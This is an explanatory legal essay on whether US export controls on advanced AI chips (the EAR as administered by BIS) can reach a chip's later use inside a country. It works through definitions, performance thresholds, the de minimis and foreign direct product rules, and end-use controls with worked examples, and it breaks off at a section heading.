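# Whether AI chip export controls can follow a chip into domestic use

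## The chips, the rules and two meanings of domestic use

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and for what purpose. The main US rules for commercial goods are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Since October 2022 BIS has used the EAR to restrict sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, above all to China.

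Siwen Cremean, then a law student at Berkeley, starts from the usual picture of export controls in *AI Export Controls* (2025), describing them as federal regulations that restrict the cross-border movement of goods, services, technology, information and money. Parts of the EAR also apply to a chip because of where it was made, the tools used to make it or the countries it has passed through, and they continue to apply after the shipment is over. Such a rule may cover a chip because it once crossed a border, but whether it can govern what the owner later does with the chip inside one country depends heavily on the country.

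### Use abroad and use in the United States

Domestic use here means use of a chip inside the country where it is installed. This covers two situations that have little in common legally.

When a company in Malaysia buys US-designed chips, installs them near Johor and runs them for its customers, Malaysia can treat this as domestic use. For the United States, it is use abroad of a controlled item. US export law has long covered some of what can happen next, such as a resale to another Malaysian firm. Since 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), US law has also required a new license if a foreign data center, after receiving its chips, begins to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

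If a company instead imports the same chips and installs them in Texas, nothing has left the United States, and a limit on their use would restrict domestic activity. Import law and the US Constitution are at least as relevant to such a limit as export law is. The phrase "the controls follow the chip" describes this case poorly, though it fits much of the Malaysian case.

In the Malaysian case, a customer in Shenzhen can rent the chips near Johor over a network, so they are in domestic use in Malaysia while the person who benefits is in China. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had previously advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

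### One chip's route to a data center

Producing an ordinary data-center chip involves many border crossings. Nvidia designs its H100, a widely used AI processor announced in 2022, largely in California. It sends the layout as a data file to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers by photolithography, etching and deposition. The high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor comes mostly from South Korea. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers fit the packaged chips into servers at plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere, and the servers go to data centers in places such as Texas or Malaysia.

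An H100 in Texas or Malaysia has crossed at least one international border as a finished chip before it is switched on, and its components have crossed others. Like the H100, the processors that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers depend on TSMC.

BIS assumes this geography in its licensing terms. A January 2026 rule that opened a path for some older chips to reach China requires exporters to show that the sales will not divert global foundry capacity from chips for US end users, according to the Federal Register. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* that the rule also requires independent testing of these chips in the United States, and that President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on specified chips as they enter. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in China therefore travels to the United States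 and back across the Pacific.

Some AI chips are used in the country where they were made. Chinese companies use processors made in Chinese factories, and a data center in Taiwan can run chips that have never left the island in finished form. TSMC has also made wafers for Nvidia in Arizona since 2025, though most of the advanced packaging capacity those wafers need has been in Taiwan. Apart from these exceptions, a rule covering any chip that has ever crossed a border would apply to nearly all AI computing, including nearly all of it in the United States. It would treat a hospital in Ohio the same as a weapons laboratory in a hostile state. A workable rule needs further conditions, such as who uses the chip, where, for what and in what quantity.

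It is also unclear what such a test would count. The design file crosses a border, and so may the wafer, the memory, the package and the server. In a note to the EAR, written for a rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS treats wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging as parts of producing an integrated circuit. The note does not settle a chip's origin for every purpose, but on the same approach a chip from an Arizona wafer that TSMC packages in Taiwan would be partly a Taiwanese product.

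### Export, reexport and transfer (in-country)

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches most license requirements under the EAR to three kinds of event, so crossing a border is not the only test. It defines these events in *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the regulations.

Section 734.13 defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. The definition also covers certain transfers of control over spacecraft and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, known as a deemed export. Deemed exports do not include hardware, so an employer in Texas who lets a foreign engineer handle an H100 has not exported the chip.

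For hardware such as a chip, a reexport (section 734.14) means sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. Stops on the way do not change the destination, so BIS treats an item that passes through Singapore on its way to China as an export or reexport to China.

A transfer (in-country) (section 734.16) is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. It is the only one of the three that can happen without the chip crossing a border or moving at all. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* describes it more narrowly, as a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another inside a single foreign country. The regulation is the binding text, and under its wording an owner can make a transfer by putting its own chips to a different end use. Morrison Foerster reports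 that in January 2026 a European company settled with BIS for $1.5 million because its subsidiary in China had moved chipmaking items within the country to a factory on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that need special permission to receive US goods.

The terms apply to events outside the United States only if the H100 is already subject to the EAR.

| Event | Term in the EAR |
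|---|---|
| Nvidia sends the layout file from California to Taiwan | Export |
| A manufacturer ships the packaged chip from Taiwan to a server plant in Mexico | Reexport |
| The plant ships the finished server from Mexico to Texas | None of the three |
| The owner moves the server from Texas to Ohio | None of the three |
| The owner sells the used server to a buyer in Brazil and ships it there | Export |
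| A manufacturer ships a server from Taiwan to Malaysia | Reexport |
| The Malaysian owner sells the server to another company in Malaysia | Transfer (in-country) |

The delivery from Mexico to Texas is only an import, because the server crosses an international border but neither leaves the United States nor moves from one foreign country to another. The move from Texas to Ohio is expressly excluded. Under section 734.18(a)(4), shipping or transferring items within the United States, including its territories, is not an export, reexport or transfer.

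The license requirement in the November 2026 rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). Under the definitions above, a delivery to a data center in Texas is none of these. In the rule's preamble, BIS says the restriction applies to chips for use in data centers "wherever located", which on its face includes Texas, but in the summary it refers to "overseas data centers".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines "transfer" separately from "transfer (in-country)". Plain "transfer" covers shipments within the United States as well as outside it, so a provision that uses it may reach further than one that uses "transfer (in-country)".

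### Jurisdiction, licenses and knowledge

An item is "subject to the EAR" if it falls within BIS's jurisdiction. A license requirement is a separate rule that a particular transaction in that item needs BIS's permission. In section 734.2(a)(3), BIS warns against confusing the two. Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, whether or not it was ever abroad. That includes the H100 in the Texas data center and the chair in the control room, but the owner needs no export license to use either.

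Jurisdiction also extends to many goods abroad, including foreign-made chips that fall under the foreign direct product rule because US technology, software or equipment was used to make them. Whether a transaction in such an item needs a license depends on the item's classification on the Commerce Control List, destination, end user and end use. Advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them have their own entries on the list, chiefly 3A090 and 4A090. The chair is EAR99, the label for items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry on the list.

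License requirements that depend on use often apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. In the EAR, BIS defines the word more broadly than people use it in conversation. It covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS infers such awareness from conscious disregard of known facts and from willful avoidance of facts. The high-probability wording is aimed at willful blindness. A post on NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, traces it to the US law against foreign bribery, which has contained it since 1988, and says it was added to the EAR in 1996.

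Suppose a distributor sells 2,000 H100s to a company whose building has power for fifty, and asks no questions. The distributor cannot excuse itself by saying nobody told it where the chips would go. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS guidance from May 2025 lists power, cooling and floor space among the things a seller should compare with the customer's claims. The words "future occurrence" matter for controls on use because the use has not happened at the time of sale. A seller has knowledge of a restricted use if it sees a high probability of one, but generally not if it checked properly and found no sign of one, even if the customer later changes its plans. Some requirements apply regardless of what the seller knows about use. An exporter who ships an H100 to China without a license, for example, has broken the rules whatever it believed about the chip's purpose.

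### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a number to separate powerful chips from ordinary ones, and its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models' computation consists largely of such steps. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of bits in each number. Including it puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale, because a processor typically runs about twice as fast when its numbers are half as long.

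The H100 version for large servers has a peak of 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. With 8-bit numbers the rate doubles to 989.5 trillion, which gives the same TPP (2 × 989.5 × 8). Nvidia also advertises double these speeds by assuming that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but those figures do not count toward TPP. The 64-bit result is far lower than 15,832, and BIS uses the highest result.

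The main control threshold, which BIS set in October 2023, is a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. For groups of chips, BIS adds up the TPP of each chip to get aggregate TPP. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a rounder estimate of 750 from the news site TechCrunch. TPP is a theoretical peak, so it doesn't depend on how much a chip is used.

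### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS released the first of the current chip rules on 7 October 2022. These covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them with effect from 16 November 2023 and kept the license requirement for the whole of China (National Law Review, 2023). In December 2024 BIS added controls on chipmaking equipment and widened the foreign direct product rules. In January 2025 it issued two more rules within two days: the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), aimed at chip foundries and packaging companies. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule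 and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, but the text stayed in the regulations. The April 2026 edition of Part 734 still contained the rule's provision on model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI system. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The rule on remote access came into force on 19 November 2026. It also added license requirements for five more countries and formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

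In its November 2026 rule, BIS uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", citing Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, in a footnote. The rule's "advanced SI semiconductors" are the same kind of product as the advanced AI chips in earlier rules and fall under the same 3A090 and 4A090 entries. The new term does not imply that the chips run, or could run, a system more capable than a human.

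## How a chip becomes subject to US export law and stays so

The license requirements for exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of AI chips apply to items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines these items in section 734.3 of the regulations. An item qualifies if it is in the United States, if it is of US origin, if it is foreign-made but contains enough controlled US content, or if a foreign manufacturer made it with certain US technology, software or equipment. A chip can meet different conditions at different times, which is the main reason the status is so hard to lose.

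The regulations exclude published information and items that another agency controls exclusively, such as weapons on the State Department's Munitions List. Neither exclusion covers an ordinary AI chip.

### Location and origin

Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, whoever made it. An inventory record or serial number from a machine in Virginia is enough to show that the EAR applies to it. The rule also covers goods in a foreign trade zone, where importers can hold merchandise before paying duty, and goods passing through the United States between two other countries. A pallet of H100s flown from Taipei to Mexico through Anchorage is subject to the EAR while it is in Alaska.

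As worded, section 734.3(a)(1) covers an item only while it is in the United States. If a Virginia company imports a foreign-made office chair and later sells it to a buyer in Dublin, the shipment out of Virginia is an export and has to comply with the EAR. Once the chair is in Dublin, its earlier presence in the United States no longer makes it subject to the EAR.

Items of US origin are subject to the EAR "wherever located", with no time limit. Origin depends on where the item was made, so the evidence is a production record. Section 734.3 contains no test for the origin of a product made in several countries, such as a chip that TSMC fabricates in Arizona and packages in Taiwan. The owner of an AI chip seldom has to settle its origin, because a chip that is not of US origin will usually be subject to the EAR anyway, as a foreign product made with US technology. Origin can matter when someone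 builds the chip into a foreign-made machine, because only US-origin parts count toward the machine's US content.

### US parts in foreign products

BIS disregards American parts in a foreign-made product up to a limit called the de minimis level. Under section 734.4, the product stays outside the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up 25 percent or less of its value. The limit is 10 percent for products going to Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which contain countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

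Supplement no. 2 to part 734 contains the method. US-origin content is "controlled" if it would need a license when shipped by itself to the country where the finished product is going, so a part can count for one buyer and not for another. The manufacturer values the parts at their fair market price where it builds the product, and the product at its fair market price where it sells it. The calculation is then a simple share:

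US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100

Suppose a company in Munich builds a general-purpose server without AI chips and sells it for $40,000. The server contains $7,200 of US-made electronics that would need a license for Vietnam, and $4,000 of US-made fans and power supplies that would not. Assume no special threshold applies.

| Sale | Controlled US content | Price of server | US share | Limit | Result |
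|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Vietnam | $7,200 | $40,000 | 18% | 25% | Outside the EAR |
| To Vietnam, after prices fall | $7,200 | $28,000 | 25.7% | 25% | Subject to the EAR |
| To Cuba | $11,200 | $40,000 | 28% | 10% | Subject to the EAR |

The fans and power supplies count toward the US share for Cuba because nearly all US goods need a license to go there. Even without them, the server would exceed the 10 percent limit, at 18 percent. In the second sale to Vietnam, the server and its parts are the same, but a drop in the market price of servers has brought it under US jurisdiction. A US share of exactly 25 percent, which here would be $10,000 of parts in a $40,000 server, leaves the product outside US jurisdiction, since the limit is "25% or less".

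US software that the Munich company configures for the server and ships with it can count as part of the product in the calculation, but only if the software is EAR99 or BIS controls it solely for anti-terrorism reasons. The company has to separately assess any other US software, including much encryption software.

The company makes the calculation itself, and no US official has to approve it beforehand. Its best evidence is a bill of materials that gives the origin, classification and price of every part. For foreign software and technology, BIS also requires a record of the calculation method, including whether the values are real market prices or estimates based on costs.

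For some products the limit is zero, so a single US part is enough. The example closest to AI chips is the equipment used to make them. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* widened the rules on foreign chipmaking equipment. Under section 734.4(a)(8), certain machines bound for Macau or a country in Group D:5 are subject to the EAR if they contain any US-origin integrated circuit on the Commerce Control List, unless an exclusion from the license requirement applies. A $10 million deposition machine shipped from a factory in Singapore to Shanghai can therefore be subject to the EAR because of a $30 chip in its controller.

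Zero thresholds also apply to some encryption and jet-engine technology, to certain military and satellite parts, and to high-performance foreign computers that contain controlled US-origin processors under entry 3A001 and are going to a group of countries that includes China. As of August 2026, section 734.4(a) had no general zero threshold for AI chips under entry 3A090.

The de minimis calculation is a poor measure of the US contribution to an AI chip. Nvidia's work on an H100 is mostly design, which is technology, and section 734.3(a)(3) does not count technology as a component of hardware. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan from an American layout, with memory from South Korea, may contain almost no US-origin parts. BIS bases its jurisdiction over such a chip on how the manufacturer made it.

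### Foreign chips made with US technology

A foreign-made product can be subject to the EAR because it is the "direct product" of US technology or software, the EAR's term for the immediate product of using a technology or software. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* notes that a foreign direct product rule can apply to something with no US-origin content. Section 734.9 contains several of these rules, for different products and destinations. BIS gathered them there in 2022 and explained in the Federal Register (2022) that placing them in part 734 clarifies that their purpose is to determine whether a foreign product is subject to the EAR.

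The rule for AI chips is section 734.9(h). A chip has to meet a production test, a product test and a destination test.

A chip can meet the production test in two ways. It can be the direct product of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of the listed entries, which include software and technology for developing and producing semiconductors. It can also come from a plant outside the United States if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. A major component is equipment essential to production, and the definition expressly includes testing equipment.

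The plant alternative can cover a chip even if neither the chip nor the machine used to make it has ever been in the United States. Suppose engineers in the United States write the software for an etching machine, a company uses that software to build the machine in Malaysia, and a Taiwanese foundry uses the machine to make a chip. The chip meets the test if the software falls under a listed entry and the machine is essential to production. One such machine in the plant is enough, since the test has no minimum share comparable to the 25 percent for parts.

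The product test covers chips and computers under entry 3A090 or 4A090, or one of the related .z entries, along with certain technology for these products. An H100 passes, but an ordinary microcontroller does not, even if TSMC makes it with the same US-derived equipment.

The destination test requires "knowledge" that the chip, or certain equipment it will be built into, is going to "any location worldwide". This part excludes almost nothing, because every chip has a destination. A separate branch covers technology that a restricted company has developed for producing a mask, wafer or die. A chip layout from a designer in Shanghai can fall under this branch when the designer sends the file to a foundry in another country.

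According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the October 2023 version of the destination test applied worldwide only when the chip was for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 widened the test to all destinations. While BIS left that rule unenforced, it was unclear which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule settled whether the test still applied worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS removed the foreign direct product rule for AI model weights.

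If a Norwegian company buys Taiwan-made H100s for a data center in Oslo, the chips are now subject to the EAR from the factory onward, even though delivering them to Oslo ordinarily requires no license. Under the 2023 scope, they were generally outside the EAR until somebody took steps to send them to a controlled destination or a restricted company. The change matters a great deal for the November 2026 rule, which requires a license when a foreign data center changes its use of chips it already has. BIS can apply that rule in Oslo because the chips are already within its jurisdiction. Under the 2023 scope, it would probably have had to argue that renting computing power to a Chinese customer made the chips themselves destined for that customer.

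Under some other rules in section 734.9, a chip's status still depends more on the buyer and the transaction than on the chip itself. One of these rules can make a modest Taiwan-made chip subject to the EAR when a company marked "footnote 1" on the Entity List, such as Huawei, is a party to the sale. The same chip may be outside the EAR when a German toymaker buys it.

This route is harder to prove than the others. A foundry knows which machines it owns, and the makers of those machines know whose technology they used, but a company that buys a server from a reseller knows neither. BIS offers a model certificate for suppliers, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the supplements to part 734. An authorized official of the supplier signs it to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the item would be subject to the EAR if a future transaction met the destination or end-user conditions of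 a foreign direct product rule. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not accept it alone as sufficient due diligence. BIS can also inform a company directly that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR. If it does so orally, it must send written notice within two working days.

None of this is much of an obstacle for an H100, because its design and manufacture depend on US software and equipment and its classification is well known. The difficult cases are chips whose performance or purpose the manufacturer does not know.

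### The presumption for chips from foundries

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. It can measure a chip's area and count its transistors from the layout file, but it relies on the designer for much of what it knows about the finished product. A customer who wants to hide an AI processor can describe it as a chip for something else. If the foundry believes the description, it may treat the chip as outside entry 3A090, and the chip then fails the product test in section 734.9(h).

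The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. BIS said the rule responded to public requests for more due diligence procedures and would help foundries and outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test chips for others. When one of these companies wants to export, reexport or transfer (in-country) an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful processors, and that its designer intends it for data centers. The term covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process. Many phone and laptop processors qualify, so the presumption starts out covering far more than AI chips.

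The presumption is a classification rule, but it also affects jurisdiction, because a note to section 734.9(h) refers to it and a chip that counts as 3A090.a meets the product test. A foundry that cannot rebut the presumption must therefore treat a phone processor as an AI chip. By its terms the presumption applies to foundries and OSATs, but a distributor who later resells the chip classifies it by its actual characteristics.

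The January 2025 rule left several ways to overcome the presumption, which BIS described in the Federal Register in April 2026 as involving approved designers, authorized designers and approved OSATs. Approved designers are companies that BIS has listed after they applied. Authorized designers qualify by meeting criteria in Note 1 to entry 3A090.a, which include the location of their headquarters. A foundry or an approved OSAT could also attest to the finished chip's characteristics, chiefly that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has about 80 billion and a recent phone processor around 20 billion, so the transistor count distinguishes them fairly well even if the designer has lied about the chip's purpose.

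In November 2026 BIS made the presumption stricter by narrowing these ways to overcome it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that two of them no longer apply if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The designer generally has to be approved or authorized. The article advises foundries to check the two locations separately, since either is enough to rule out those two ways.

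A company in São Paulo might design a phone processor with 20 billion transistors and have a Taiwanese foundry make it. Before 19 November 2026, the foundry could package the chip and attest to its low transistor count. That attestation no longer works for a Brazilian designer, so the foundry has to treat the phone processor as a data-center chip unless the designer is approved or authorized.

BIS also added a requirement, under section 744.23, that a foundry or OSAT get a license to ship a covered advanced logic chip under 3A090.a anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. A shipment from Taiwan to Germany can need a license for this reason alone. Holland & Knight notes that companies headquartered outside Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5 cannot qualify as authorized. The firm names Israel as an important example and expects immediate disruption for Israeli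 designers without existing approval.

BIS made the change because a gap remained after it had stopped direct sales. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists three ways a Chinese company could still obtain advanced computing power: renting it from a foreign data center, diverting chips through another country, or designing its own chips and having a foundry outside China make them. The presumption addresses the last of these. It burdens honest designers in the affected countries, who now need BIS's approval for chips that have little to do with AI.

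### What ends the status

Section 734.3 sets no expiry date. A US-origin chip remains subject to the EAR "wherever located", and a foreign-made chip under section 734.9(h) remains subject while it is outside the United States and still meets that section's tests.

A chip remains subject to the EAR after resale, because none of the provisions depends on who owns it, how many owners it has had, or whether the present owner ever dealt with an American company. Morrison Foerster stresses that the November 2026 rule applies to a later change in use even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. An export license permits only a particular transaction, and the chip is still subject to the EAR afterward.

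A chip's age has no direct effect on whether it is subject to the EAR, but BIS can change the classification of an old chip. If BIS raised its performance thresholds enough that the H100 no longer fell under 3A090, an H100 made in Taiwan and installed in Oslo would no longer meet the product test in section 734.9(h). It would then no longer be subject to the EAR unless another foreign direct product rule covered it. A chip made entirely in the United States would stay subject to the EAR because of its origin, though under a less strict classification. BIS has not taken this step. In January 2026 it relaxed its review of license applications for certain older chips without changing their status.

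The rules are more complicated when a chip is built into another product. Under the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, a foreign-made 3A090 chip remains subject to the EAR after it is installed in a foreign-made board, server or other item, according to the National Law Review. If the chip is of US origin, the de minimis rule may put the finished product outside the EAR. For example, if a company in Japan puts one $25,000 US-made chip into a $1.5 million industrial scanner, the chip accounts for 1.7 percent of the value, and the scanner is outside the EAR under the ordinary thresholds. The odd result is that a chip made in Arizona is easier to take outside US export controls this way than one made in Taiwan. If someone later removes the US-made chip from the scanner, the chip is again subject to the EAR as a US-origin item. The November 2026 rule also removes the de minimis allowance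 for restricted data-center use.

The allowance helps little with servers. If a Mexican factory puts eight $25,000 chips of US origin into a server that sells for $280,000, the chips alone make up 71 percent of its value. If the chips are Taiwanese, they don't count toward the US share, but the server usually falls under entry 4A090 or a .z entry and is subject to the EAR as a foreign direct product.

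Section 734.9 applies to foreign-made items outside the United States, so it stops applying to an H100 when the chip enters the country. The chip remains subject to the EAR because it is now in the United States. If it leaves, section 734.9(h) applies again.

In a few cases, an item leaves the EAR but comes under a different set of controls. If the Defense Department sells an item to a foreign government under its Foreign Military Sales program, the Arms Export Control Act governs it instead of the EAR. An item also leaves the EAR if it comes under the State Department's exclusive control as a defense article.

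### Four chips

An H100 that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor ships straight to Malaysia never enters the United States. On the usual view of where a chip is made, it is not of US origin, and its US-origin parts are unlikely to reach 25 percent of its value. It is still subject to the EAR under section 734.9(h) because it falls under 3A090, it was made with US software and equipment, and the rule covers Malaysia as it does any other location. The evidence is the chip's classification and the general knowledge that TSMC uses US-derived tools. Since 19 November 2026, the shipment has also needed a license, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files the monthly reports that BIS requires.

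If the distributor instead sends the same chip to Virginia, the chip is subject to the EAR from arrival because it is in the United States. The same would be true of a chip with no other American connection, so nobody has to investigate the foundry's equipment. As with the server in Texas, neither the import nor the use needs an export license.

The Virginia owner may later send the chip to a subsidiary in Ireland for a year and then bring it back. The outbound shipment is an export. In Ireland, the chip is subject to the EAR as a foreign direct product or, if it was made in the United States, as a US-origin item. When it returns, it is again subject to the EAR because of its location. The chip remains subject to the EAR throughout, although the legal basis changes twice. The foreign-made chair from the same office would have stopped being subject to the EAR on arrival in Ireland, since no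 foreign direct product rule covers an ordinary chair there. Ireland is not among the countries for which AI chips generally need a license, so the owner would mainly have to check who will use the chip there and for what.

A processor that a Chinese company designs and a Chinese foundry makes with some American equipment can be subject to the EAR even if no US company has sold the chip or seen the design and the chip never leaves one province. The chip is subject if it falls under 3A090 and the US-derived equipment counts as a major component of the plant, or if the designer used listed software that is subject to the EAR. "Any location worldwide" includes China, so a sale from a Shanghai foundry to a data center in Beijing is a transfer (in-country) that needs a license. BIS took this position in its May 2025 guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of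 Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that BIS presumes the chips required a US authorization that nobody obtained.

The facts are much harder to establish for the Chinese processor than for the H100. An investigator would need to know which machines the foundry used, whether they were essential to production and whose technology went into them, and the foundry has strong reasons not to disclose this. If the plant's equipment and software involved no relevant US technology, and the chip's US content did not exceed the de minimis level, the processor would not be subject to the EAR. It would become subject to them if someone shipped it to the United States.

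## How US law reaches use inside a foreign country

A chip in Malaysia can remain subject to the EAR for its whole working life without any limit on what its owner does with it, because BIS usually needs an event to trigger a license requirement. Once the chip is installed, the most important such event is a transfer (in-country), which is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

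BIS's current definition of an in-country transfer, in *Transfer (in-country)* (2016), dates from June 2016. The agency's guidance for holders abroad was last updated in October 2015, which is probably why it still has a narrower definition. BIS already controlled some in-country transfers before 2016. *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) added them to its control on nuclear uses, to match the wording of its controls on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons. According to the Federal Register (2016), the rules apply to foreign persons as well as US persons.

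A transfer needs a license only if another provision requires one because of the country, the recipient or the intended use. For most companies on the Entity List, BIS requires a license for any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods.

### Resale, relocation, new owners and new purposes

If a Malaysian company with 500 H100s in Johor sells them to another company in Malaysia, the sale is a transfer (in-country) because the end user changes. Before November 2026, the seller generally needed a license only if it knew of a restricted buyer or use. It now needs a license for the sale itself, unless the exception for buyers with a US headquarters or parent applies. The seller applies for the license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip holder outside the United States can file online after registering for a company identification number, so the American company that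 first exported the chips does not have to apply.

If the owner moves the servers several hundred kilometers to its own building in Penang and runs the same work there, the move is not a transfer, because neither the end use nor the end user changes. Nobody has to apply for a license unless an existing one limits the chips to the first site. If the owner instead trucks the servers across the causeway to Singapore, the short trip is a reexport, and the owner has to apply.

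Changes of ownership are harder to classify because the definition does not mention title. If the company sells its servers to a bank and leases them back, it still runs them, so the end user has arguably not changed. The definition also does not clearly cover a share sale. If a group based in Shanghai buys the shares of the Malaysian company, the same legal entity still operates the same machines. But the company now has an ultimate parent in China, which affects every later shipment of advanced chips to it.

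*Intra Company Transfer* (2009) explains that companies with several branches or subsidiaries in one foreign country must seek authorization for transfers between them. A subsidiary that hands servers to another would apply for authorization, even though the group has sold nothing.

An owner can change a chip's purpose without involving another party. A company in Guangzhou might buy ordinary server processors for its payroll system and later decide to build them into a supercomputer. If the new use is restricted, the company has to get a license first. The change may leave no invoice, delivery or customs record, so BIS would normally learn of it only from the company, an employee or an inspection.

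### Supercomputers and chip factories in China

The main older control on computing use is section 744.23, which BIS introduced in October 2022 and has amended several times. The version current to early 2025, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a license if a person knows, at the time of the export, reexport or transfer (in-country), that the item is destined for a listed use.

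One listed use is a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. The EAR glossary defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing or 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. By Nvidia's peak figures for the H100, about 3,000 chips would reach the threshold.

The supercomputer control mostly concerns less powerful parts, because AI chips under entry 3A090 already need a license for China. It covers several categories of ordinary processors, computers and encryption products, as well as parts for operating, maintaining or repairing a supercomputer. If a distributor in Shanghai sells a network card for a supercomputer in Wuxi, the sale can need a US license even though the seller and the buyer are both Chinese and the card was already in China. This applies only if the card is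 subject to the EAR and falls under one of the listed entries.

The control on chip factories is broader. It covers any item subject to the EAR if the sender knows it will be used to develop or produce chips at a plant in a D:5 country or Macau that makes advanced-node chips, such as logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below. Even a US-made pump that is not on the Commerce Control List can be covered. BIS excludes assembly, testing and packaging steps that do not alter a chip's technology level.

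BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a license for a certain customer because the risk of diversion to one of these uses is too high. A company that hasn't received a notice must still comply with the general rule.

### Chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended section 744.23 to extend it to computing outside the countries it was trying to restrict. Companies now needed a license to send advanced computing items to third countries if the items were "for an entity" headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. The regulation gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud or data server provider located elsewhere.

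For example, a distributor in Hamburg could sell H100s from its warehouse to either of two customers in Frankfurt, a German-owned data center or a German subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. Both customers are German companies under German law, and the chips would stay in Germany either way. Under the 2023 rule, the sale to the subsidiary is a transfer (in-country) for which the distributor must apply for a US license, while the sale to the German-owned company ordinarily does not need one.

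The license policy also depends on the parent company. In the early 2025 text, BIS applies a presumption of denial to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, with some exceptions for less powerful chips and items with foreign substitutes. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries get a presumption of approval, unless a company from a D:5 country or Macau holds a majority stake.

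The 2023 provision clearly covered a purchase by a Chinese-owned company. It was less clear whether chips bought by a Malaysian company were "for" a Chinese customer that would only rent them. The National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly include such rentals. In November 2026 BIS said the rule had covered some of these rentals from the start, a claim about past transactions that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

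### License conditions and later holders

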